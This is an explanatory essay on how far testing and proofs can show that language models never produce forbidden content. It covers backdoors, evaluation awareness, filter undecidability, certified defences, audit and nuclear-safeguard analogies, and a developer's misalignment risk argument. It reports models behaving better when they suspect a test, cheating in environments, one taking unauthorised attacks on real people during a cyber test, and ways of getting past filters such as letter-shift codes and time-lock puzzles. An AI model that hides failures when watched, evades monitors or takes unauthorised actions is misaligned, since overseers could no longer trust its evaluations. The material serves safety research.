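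This doesn't help a tester whose search found nothing, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger and such a tester has none. Kaneko says the result is about reconstructing the rule, which is different from detecting that a backdoor exists or finding one input that activates it.

A search has practically no chance of finding a signature-based backdoor, so finding nothing barely changes the probability that the model has one. These theorems don't show that such backdoors are common. An attacker needs control over the training or the weights to plant one, so the best evidence that a model has no such backdoor is a trustworthy account of who trained it and how. If a model comes from an unknown source, more testing can't replace that account.

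### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could still produce the content in ordinary use, without an attacker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

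The 96% is the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test, not the share in which it concluded that it was, let alone changed its behaviour. It may also raise this possibility in many real conversations, and then its suspicions would hardly distinguish tests from use. So the figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse with real users, but it does mean that testers can't assume the model was unaware of being tested. They can't rely on the other 4% of cases either, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

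Anthropic has looked inside the model for more direct evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that an internal sense of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse.

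Experiments have given different results on how much the suggestion of a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues added or removed thoughts about being tested in the written reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most.

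*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results greatly, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This might explain part of peralice's result, since the added line mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark.

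Recognising a test can make a model look better or worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that the model may behave well because it is being checked, or badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. The paper studies an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. In replays of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

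A clean result deserves less trust if the model may have suspected a test and hidden its failures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a failure, and a search would find 60% of failures if the model didn't suspect a test. If the model does suspect one and hides half of the failures the search would have found, the search finds only 30%, and a clean result leaves a 41% chance of a failure instead of 29%. Testers usually don't know what share the model hides. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

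Testers can try to make a model respond as if it were not being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what the difference should be because they had trained it into the model, but testers looking for an unknown tendency don't have that information.

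*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes another approach. Testers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue from the same starting point. This gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, because the test is almost the same as ordinary use. But the test is better at measuring the model's average behavior than at finding the worst case, because people wrote the prompts for an earlier model and few of them were trying hard to make it misbehave.

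## Proving that no prompt can produce the content

However long a red team searches, it leaves almost every possible prompt untried. A proof can cover all prompts without testing any, and for one narrow kind of ban, the proof is only a few lines long.

Suppose a developer puts a filter between the model and the user. The filter waits for the complete answer and searches it for an exact copy of the novel's paragraph. If it finds one, it sends a fixed apology that doesn't contain the paragraph. Otherwise it sends the answer unchanged. In both cases, the message the user receives doesn't contain the paragraph. This is true for every prompt, because the argument assumes nothing about the prompt or the model.

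The argument assumes that every answer passes through the filter and that the filter compares the same characters the user sees. Even then, the user could get the paragraph in two halves across two messages.

Amer and colleagues point out that a filter can enforce a ban on any "regular" set of phrasings just as exactly. A set is regular if a program can recognise its members by reading the text once with a fixed amount of memory. Such a filter can ignore punctuation and capital letters, so it would catch the paragraph even if a comma were moved.

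A filter that blocks a specific sentence would not catch a paraphrase, a translation or a simple code. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, shift every letter three places along the alphabet, so that "allanimalsareequal" becomes "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo". The filter passes the coded sentence, and the user can shift the letters back. Users can also assemble forbidden content from permitted pieces. For example, someone could ask for the separate functions of a ransomware program in different conversations, where each looks harmless, and then put them together.

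### Confirming harm and confirming safety

Most bans that people care about concern what a text means or does. For some of these, no algorithm can check every case.

If a model accepts prompts of any length, always picks the most probable token and always finishes its answer, a program can search for a prompt that produces the banned paragraph by trying every one-token prompt, then every two-token prompt, and so on. If such a prompt exists, the program eventually finds it and stops, with that prompt as proof. If none exists, the program runs for ever, and nobody watching can tell whether there is no such prompt or the program just hasn't reached it yet.

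Computer scientists call a question decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may never finish when the answer is "no". Some semi-decidable questions are also decidable because another method, such as the proof about the filter, settles the "no" cases.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that it is not decidable whether a given computer program will eventually stop. If a checker could always tell, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker exists.

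No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will delete the user's files. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, deletes the files. The new program deletes the files exactly when P stops, so a perfect detector of file-deleting programs could also tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete".

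Rice's theorem covers the results that programs return, but a program can delete files without ever returning a result. Amer and colleagues therefore prove a version about actions, which implies that harm is easier to confirm than safety. We can confirm that a program does harm by running it and waiting for the harmful action. But no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program. If one existed, we could run it alongside the test for harm and wait for either to finish. That would decide whether any given program is safe, which the theorem rules out.

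Glukhov and colleagues used Rice's theorem to show that no filter can block every malicious program a language model might write and pass every harmless one. They acknowledged that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and offered a second argument for outputs of limited length. Suppose a filter must treat a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden whenever the recipient can decode it. Without information about which codes the recipient knows, any text might be a forbidden one in code, so the filter must block everything or pass everything.

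Under this argument, a soup recipe counts as forbidden if some conceivable code would turn it into bomb instructions, which is a very demanding standard. In practice, the user usually has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that checks the prompt may detect that explanation. Still, the argument shows that a filter can't determine from a text alone what it means to its recipient.

### When a perfect guard exists

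Amer and colleagues work out which bans a filter can enforce perfectly. Their filter, called a guard, is an algorithm that takes the prompt and the output as input, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. Their main theorem assumes that every finite string is a possible output of the model, for some prompt and some random choices. Under this assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

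One direction of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm can decide whether any text is forbidden, the guard just runs that algorithm.

For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a text w is forbidden. We go through all combinations of prompts and random choices until one makes the model produce w. This search always ends, because every string is a possible output. We then run the guard on that prompt and w. Its result is correct because the guard is exact, so this procedure is an algorithm that decides the policy.

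If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, someone could correct them with a list of exceptions and get an exact guard, which an undecidable policy cannot have. A sound guard's only mistakes are blocking permitted outputs, so it must block infinitely many of them.

The theorem concerns the number of mistakes, not how often they happen. Suppose a finite list of texts accounts for 99.9999% of a chatbot's outputs. A guard that passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden text through, and it wrongly blocks at most one output in a million. Such a guard exists for every policy, even an undecidable one. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can sort every such list into permitted and forbidden texts, so someone may have to find another way to classify them.

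A guard that isn't sound can have a low average error and still fail against attackers, who search for its mistakes. For undecidable policies, Amer and colleagues therefore recommend rules that state the tolerated error rate and the assumed adversary.

They also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can always tell from a guard's code whether the guard is sound. An inspector may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound. The simplest example is a guard that blocks everything.

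The theorem assumes the policy is already specified, but developers often teach a model what to avoid by showing it examples. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study a learner that sees an endless stream of texts, each labelled as belonging to a target language or a harmful one. The two languages can overlap. After some point, the learner must produce only new texts that are in the target language and not in the harmful one. Earlier research had shown that a learner can always succeed if there is no harmful language to avoid. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that adding a harmful language makes the task at least as hard as identifying a language from examples, which is impossible in general. The task is hard partly because a text that looks acceptable now may later appear with a harmful label.

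### An argument from Gödel

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that some true mathematical statements cannot be proved within a given system of rules. If the proof worked, it would be much stronger than the result on guards, because it would apply even to decidable policies.

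*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that prints the text x is longer than n bits". If n is a million, the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. A program could search for a proof of the statement for any forbidden prompt and print the first prompt for which it finds one. This program needs about 20 bits to store the number one million, plus a fixed amount of code, so it is much shorter than a million bits. If it found a proof, it would print the prompt, and the statement it had just proved would be false. It therefore never finds a proof, so some true statements of this form are unprovable.

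Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. The unprovable statements are about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, and blocking a prompt doesn't require knowing that length.

Suppose a developer forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so Vassilev's theorem implies that for some of them, no checker can prove the length of the shortest program that prints them. But a word filter can still block all of them, so the theorem doesn't show that the policy can't be enforced. The version of the theorem for prompts of limited length doesn't show this either. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker fails to prove is false, so the checker is correct not to prove it.

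Attackers could still ask for an "explosive device", and Vassilev describes many real ways to get around filters, such as role play, pictures made of text characters and gradual escalation over a conversation. These examples, like AISI's finding that every system it tested had a bypass, are much better evidence that guardrails fail than the theorem is. NIST's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when one fails is sensible whether or not the proof works.

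Hasan (2026) draws a more modest conclusion from similar mathematics in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. For any fixed verifier that never approves a violation, some cases that comply with the policy are too complex for the verifier to certify. Its only errors are therefore failures to approve compliant cases. This limit presumably applies only to policies richer than a word ban, since a word filter can certify any text without the word, however complex. Hasan suggests asking for a proof of compliance alongside each case.

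### Real models are finite

The undecidability results concern all possible programs, or models that can produce texts of any length. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, objects that the programs an intelligent system runs are not arbitrary. A person with paper and pencil could in principle carry out any program, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. Programmers have also proved important properties of particular complex programs, including an operating-system kernel, although no algorithm can do this for every program.

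A real model accepts prompts only up to a maximum length and calculates with numbers of fixed precision. If it always picks the most probable token and its answers also have a maximum length, the question is decidable, because a computer could in principle run every prompt and check whether any of them produces the content. But there are far too many prompts to run, so a practical proof needs a much faster method.

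*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies how hard such a proof can be. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The paper considers simplified ones that read an input and accept or reject it, and asks whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. Accepting can stand for producing a forbidden token. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) asks the same question about a different idealisation, in which each step of attention looks at a single position in the text instead of averaging over many.

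| Assumptions | Is the question decidable? | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, unlimited precision | No | No algorithm exists |
| Inputs up to a stated length | Yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Inputs of any length, fixed-width numbers | Yes | At least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME |
| Inputs of any length, fixed precision, attention to one position at a time | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete |

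NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" quickly, meaning in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. NEXPTIME allows exponentially more time for the check. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and as hard as anything in it. The second row has two entries because difficulty depends on how long the problem is when written down. A limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so checking inputs of that length takes a long time relative to the length of the problem. If the limit is written as a million tally marks, the same check counts as quick and the problem is NP-complete.

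A prompt that produces the content is a short proof that such a prompt exists. Even when the question is decidable, nobody knows a general way to give a comparably short proof that no prompt works, and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The hardest cases of an EXPSPACE-complete problem need memory on that scale. If every extra symbol in the description of a transformer doubled the memory required, a description of 300 symbols would need more memory cells than there are atoms in the observable universe. This memory requirement has been proved. Bergsträßer and colleagues add that no algorithm can do better than doubly exponential time, but that depends on unproved assumptions.

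Their proof uses transformers that can check a very long count. In a small example, the transformer accepts an input only if its blocks are numbered in order from 0000 to 1111 in binary. It needs only a short rule, that each number is one more than the last, but the shortest input it accepts has 16 blocks. They build on this idea to get modest-sized transformers whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, where n sets the transformer's size. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

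No real model could read such an input, so a developer doesn't need to rule it out, and the results on inputs of limited length matter more in practice. All of these are worst-case results, and a particular trained model may be much easier to analyse than a transformer built to count. However, they do show that no efficient method works for every transformer in the EXPSPACE and NEXPTIME cases, so any practical method must rely on special properties of the model or prove something weaker.

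### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, even a reasonably effective filter is impossible if it reads only prompts and has much less computing time than the model.

Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve, however many computers work on them. One proposed kind requires squaring a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before. The attacker puts a harmful request inside such a puzzle and encodes it in the choice between equally ordinary wordings of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. If solving the puzzle takes a minute and the filter has only a second,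 the filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It shows only that some models are impossible to filter. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real. In 2016, for example, attackers used a flaw that had seemed theoretical to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show whether anyone can attack today's chatbots this way.

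A developer could avoid this limit with a filter that has as much computing time as the model, but it would be expensive, and the developer would need to know that the filter is safe too. The developer could also inspect the model's internals, since the result covers only filters without access to them. The exact-string filter still works because it reads the finished answer, so it doesn't matter what was hidden in the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that filters on outputs can fail too, but their proof uses a specially constructed definition of harm that is itself hard to check.

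### What has been proved so far

To prove that a network has a property, one must first state the property mathematically. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a program that recognises animals in pictures. Nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could probably wouldn't need the network. It is much easier to state that a small change to a picture should not change the answer. Most guarantees for language models are of this kind.

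Suppose a model refuses a harmful 100-word request, and a developer wants to prove that it will still refuse if an attacker replaces a few words. The developer's system makes many copies of the request, keeps 10 randomly chosen words in each, and refuses if the model refuses most of the copies. If an attacker replaces five words, about 42% of the copies contain at least one replaced word. The other copies are unaffected. So if the model refuses 95% of the copies of the original request, it must refuse at least 53% after any such attack, and the system still refuses.

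The guarantee covers more than 10³¹ versions of the request if the attacker can choose from 50,000 words, and nobody has to try them. With six replaced words, the guaranteed share falls to 47%, and the proof fails. The developer has to estimate the 95% by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. It also does not cover a request written in a completely different way.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of random removal but leaves the operator's standing instructions intact, because applications need them to work. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) certify that a model's prediction will not change when words are replaced with synonyms. They report that their method gives stronger guarantees with less computation than earlier ones, partly because it discards altered copies that no longer make sense.

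SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in each copy of a prompt and goes with the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its guarantee. If random changes disable an attack in a share α of copies, the chance that the attack fails against N copies is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2, rounded up, to N.

With 11 copies and α = 80%, this is about 98.8%. To calculate α, the proof assumes that the attack always stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. That may be roughly true of an attack that adds a string of odd symbols, but a persuasive story in plain English can still work despite many typing errors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the attack has some chance of still working after the changes.

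Other guarantees limit what an attacker can do by tampering with the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) builds on a method that divides the data into parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for a harmless next token and 5 for a harmful one. Each altered example affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the harmless token to the harmful one. After 27 altered examples, the harmless token still leads by 33 votes to 32 at worst. The guarantee covers every way of altering up to 27 examples, including any hidden trigger they might create, but only for that choice of token after that prompt. The paper extends the method to phrases and whole conversations.

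All these methods wrap a model in a voting procedure. Proving something about the model's own calculations is harder, and researchers have so far done it only for very small models or parts of larger ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and proves an average accuracy of 99.92%.

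To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. The models pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof that used part of this explanation took only about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. An even shorter one took about 2 million but guaranteed only 70.2%. The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they assume the worst about every part of the model that the explanation leaves out, and these worst cases add up. The 95.3% guarantee allows for mistakes on almost 800,000 inputs, while the models make about 13,000 on average. A proof like this can guarantee that a model is usually right, but not that it never makes a certain mistake.

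Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give newer guarantees for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Researchers often study such a model through a stand-in, a simpler network that imitates part of it and has readable labels for its active units. Ladner and Althoff show that these labels can mislead a safety auditor. In one example, slightly rewording a request about growing a dangerous germ changed the labels from "cultivating a pathogen" to "workplace culture". They therefore prove limits on how far the stand-in can differ from the model at a given layer when someone replaces words with synonyms.

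Retraining one stand-in with these proofs in mind reduced the proven limit on the difference by about 90%. But the proof could guarantee that a label would stay in the top 20 after the synonym replacements for only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active labels. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym, so the stand-in is probably not the only reason the guarantee is weak. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time, because the available methods can't yet follow all possible rewordings through the whole model.

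Developers can get a much stronger guarantee by controlling what a model does instead of what it writes. Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that watches a running program and stops it just before any action on a list, such as deleting a file. A guard that only reads a program's text can't always determine whether the program will delete a file, but the monitor doesn't have to predict this. It prevents every listed action and never stops a program that wasn't about to take one. This works for programs of any size, including those written by a language model, as long as the monitor can detect every action and stop it in time.

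The guarantee doesn't cover harm that depends on what a permitted action means. If a program may write files and send messages, it can write harmful instructions and send them to someone. To prevent this, the monitor would have to judge the text. If the text is a script that deletes files on another computer, a second monitor on that computer can still stop the deletion.

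## Wording and checking a claim that nothing was found

A developer whose monitor blocks every file deletion can promise that no file will be deleted. For most other content, the developer can report only that testers looked for it and found nothing. Financial auditors, nuclear inspectors and vets routinely write such reports, and their professions have rules about which wording a given amount of searching justifies.

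### Two levels of assurance in an audit

Under international standards, an audit of a company's annual accounts gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. The auditors test the records, ask banks to confirm balances, and then give their opinion that the accounts are fair "in all material respects". In a review, which is cheaper and common for half-year figures, they mainly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together. This gives only limited assurance, so they write that "nothing has come to our attention" that makes them think the accounts are materially wrong.

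Auditors call an error "material" if it is large enough that it could change a reader's decisions. They set the threshold in advance, often around 5% of profit, and don't claim to have ruled out smaller errors.

AI developers often use something like the auditors' weaker wording, for example "we found no evidence that the model deceives users". Auditing standards set how much work auditors must do before writing such a sentence. AI testing has no agreed minimum, so a developer could write it after searching for a year or for an afternoon.

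Auditors also search differently for false entries and missing ones. To check that recorded sales took place, they pick entries from the accounts and look for the delivery notes. They can't find an unrecorded debt this way, because there is no entry to pick. They have to start outside the accounts, for example with suppliers' statements or payments made after the year-end, and check that the accounts include each item.

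When Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for real break-ins, the first scan missed one of the four known incidents because its transcript wasn't on the company's list of those in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling files for METR, which evaluates AI models. A more careful scan of the listed transcripts would never have revealed it. The later, much wider scan also looked for signs of internet access in transcripts that weren't on the list, which made it closer to an auditor's test for missing entries.

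The comparison with auditing fails for prompts nobody has typed. A company makes a finite number of transactions in a year, and its banks and suppliers keep their own records of many of them. A tester can check a list of known failures against transcripts and users' complaints, but no outside record shows what the model would have done with other prompts.

### Declared and undeclared uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify it by counting, weighing, sealing and filming. They can then say whether the declared material is still in peaceful use, but the country might also have undeclared material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material while the government ran a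 secret weapons programme.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model "additional protocol" to deal with this gap. Countries that adopt it must also provide information about uranium mines, research on nuclear fuel and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, including buildings with no declared material, and take swabs that may reveal traces of uranium or plutonium.

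The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements. A table by Japan's atomic energy agency, the JAEA, shows how the inspectors' conclusions for those 182 followed from their findings:

| States | Finding for 2024 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | No sign of diversion of declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
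| 92 | No sign of diversion of declared material, but no finding about undeclared material | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| 15 | None, because the state still used an outdated protocol that limits inspections | None |

The extra access is necessary for the broader conclusion but doesn't guarantee it. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, 61 received only the narrower conclusion because inspectors were still evaluating whether those states had undeclared material. The 15 states in the last row had received a conclusion the year before and lost it because access was limited, without being accused of wrongdoing.

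Inspectors can also decline to give an assurance without alleging a violation. The IAEA's director general did this when he said the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the outstanding questions.

A developer's own test results are like declared material. Outsiders can repeat the tests and confirm the results, but they need access to other records and models to find out what the developer left out. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an attempt to provide that access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

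Anthropic could still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement. This doesn't make the conclusions worthless, since the IAEA also keeps much of its evidence confidential.

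The IAEA's rights come from treaties, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would also fail the independence test for financial auditors, partly because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR had disclosed those ties. The objection is a good reason to want evaluators with legal rights of access. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times, so its reviews are more than a formality.

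Even an inspector with full legal access would find it harder to check a model than to check for uranium enrichment. Enrichment takes large amounts of equipment and can leave particles that inspectors can detect with a swab years later, while a prompt that makes a model misbehave leaves no trace until someone uses it.

### How much disease a clean survey rules out

Vets who want to declare a region free of a disease usually can't test every animal. They choose a design prevalence, which is the lowest infection rate that the survey has to be able to detect. If a share d of a large population is infected and the test catches a share s of infected animals, the chance that n randomly chosen animals all test negative is

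(1 − d·s)ⁿ.

With a design prevalence of 1% and a perfect test, this chance falls below 5% once n reaches 299. The vets can then say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the animals are infected. If the test catches only 80% of infected animals, they need 373 negative results.

Declaring a herd free of disease goes further than saying that fewer than 1% of its animals are infected, but for a contagious disease the stronger claim is reasonable. An infection usually spreads once it reaches a herd, so a herd with any infected animals will probably soon have more than 1%. If a survey rules out that level, the most likely rate is zero. A model's rare failures don't spread in this way. A model that leaks a phone number once in a million answers may keep doing so at the same rate, so testers who rule out a failure rate of 1% have no reason to infer that the rate is zero.

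Herds are also finite. In a herd of 300, a prevalence of 1% means three infected animals. If the test makes no errors, 189 negative results are enough for 95% confidence that the prevalence is below 1%, because all three infected animals would have to be among the 111 left untested. A model has so many possible prompts that trying 189 of them barely reduces the number left untested.

Finding no forbidden content in tests is less reassuring when people are trying to get it, because they look for the kinds of prompts that testers missed. Surveys for cattle disease don't have this problem, since infected cattle don't move to the farms that vets haven't visited.

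The way vets account for time applies better to models. A herd that was free of disease in January may be infected by December, because farmers buy new animals. Suppose vets think a herd has a 50% chance of being infected, then run a survey that would detect an infection 95% of the time. A clean result lowers that chance to about 5%. If the disease then has a 1% chance of entering the herd each month, the chance of infection rises to about 16% after a year. A model can change much more in a single update than a herd does in a month, so a developer may need to repeat the tests after every update.

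### A checklist, and a bad claim rewritten

The claim "The model never reveals personal data" leaves out which model it covers, what counts as personal data, who tried to extract it and how hard they tried. Amer and colleagues ask people who make such assurances to distinguish proved guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectation. The developer usually has only a measurement and some expectations, but "never" sounds like a proved guarantee.

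The table gives seven things that a claim about a model should state, with invented figures for a customer-service chatbot.

| Item | What the developer should state | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content and judge | What counts as a failure, and how many failures the judge catches | A private person's home address, phone number, identity number or diagnosis, correct or not, that the user didn't supply. The judges caught 180 of 200 planted examples. |
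| Model and filters | The exact version, instructions, tools and filters | Version 4.2 with its standard instructions, web search off and the output filter on |
| Input distribution | The population of prompts, and how the tester sampled it | One request from each of 30,000 randomly chosen English-speaking customers in the first half of March |
| Adversary and effort | Who searched, with what access and for how long | Four testers spent 200 hours on the public product and found no failure. They had earlier found 14 of 20 records planted in copies of the model. |
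| Bound and confidence | The highest rate that the evidence allows | With no failures in the sample, fewer than 0.015% of answers, at 95% confidence. There is no such bound for attackers. |
| Refutation | A result that would make the developer withdraw the claim | Nine or more failures in a new random sample of 30,000, or one attack that others can repeat |
| Expiry | When the claim stops applying | At the next change to the model, instructions, tools or filter, and after 90 days at the latest |

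A short version for a product page might read, "In March, fewer than one in 6,600 answers to ordinary English requests contained private details that the user hadn't supplied. Four testers spent 200 hours trying to extract such details and failed." It should link to the full table.

The rule of three gives a bound of 0.01% for 30,000 clean answers, but that holds only if the judges miss nothing. These judges missed 20 of the 200 planted examples, and with so few examples, their true sensitivity could be as low as 85%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each of the two estimates. The bound on the rate of bad answers the judges would catch is then 3.69/30,000, or 0.0123%. Dividing by 0.85 to account for the ones they would miss raises the bound to 0.0145%.

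The same figures can be used to test the claim. If the true rate were 0.015%, a new sample of 30,000 would contain 4.5 failures on average, and nine or more would occur only about 4% of the time, so a result that high would be evidence against the claim. A single leak would have disproved "never" but is consistent with the new claim about ordinary requests.

The new claim is also much less reassuring. If the chatbot gives a million answers a day, the bound allows up to 150 leaks a day. The search by the four testers is only moderate evidence. If readers thought there was a 50% chance that a working attack existed, and they take the team's 14 out of 20 as a sensitivity of 70%, the team's failure to find one lowers that chance to 23%. A developer who wants to promise more has to do more testing or prevent the leaks, for example by removing the private records.

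Stating which filters were active matters because results can be very different without them. In nine of AISI's 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and that the test ran without the safeguards used on generally released models such as Fable 5. The nine runs therefore don't show how often Fable 5's customers would encounter such actions.

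The developer also has to check that the filters were running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's risk assessment, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it hadn't noticed in one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content. Anthropic then retroactively changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

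### Anthropic's finding of low risk

The claim about private details concerns a failure that testers can recognise in one answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a much harder kind of claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The harms include a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

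Anthropic divides its argument into numbered claims that critics can challenge separately. It distinguishes known misalignment from unknown, and misalignment that appears almost everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The first claim is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably can't evade the company's oversight without being noticed. If that is right, the absence of serious misbehaviour in tests and monitoring is real evidence against it, because Anthropic would probably have seen some signs.

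Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its tests of current ones, and experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave. The experiments serve the same purpose as planted faults. Broad misalignment was easy to notice when researchers had created it, although accidental misalignment might be subtler.

The company also argues that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, which gives monitors many chances to catch it. If a model made 20 attempts and a monitor had an independent 20% chance of catching each one, its chance of catching at least one would be about 99%. But if a model that evades the monitor once can evade it every time, that chance stays at 20%. The argument therefore depends on the claim about covert capabilities.

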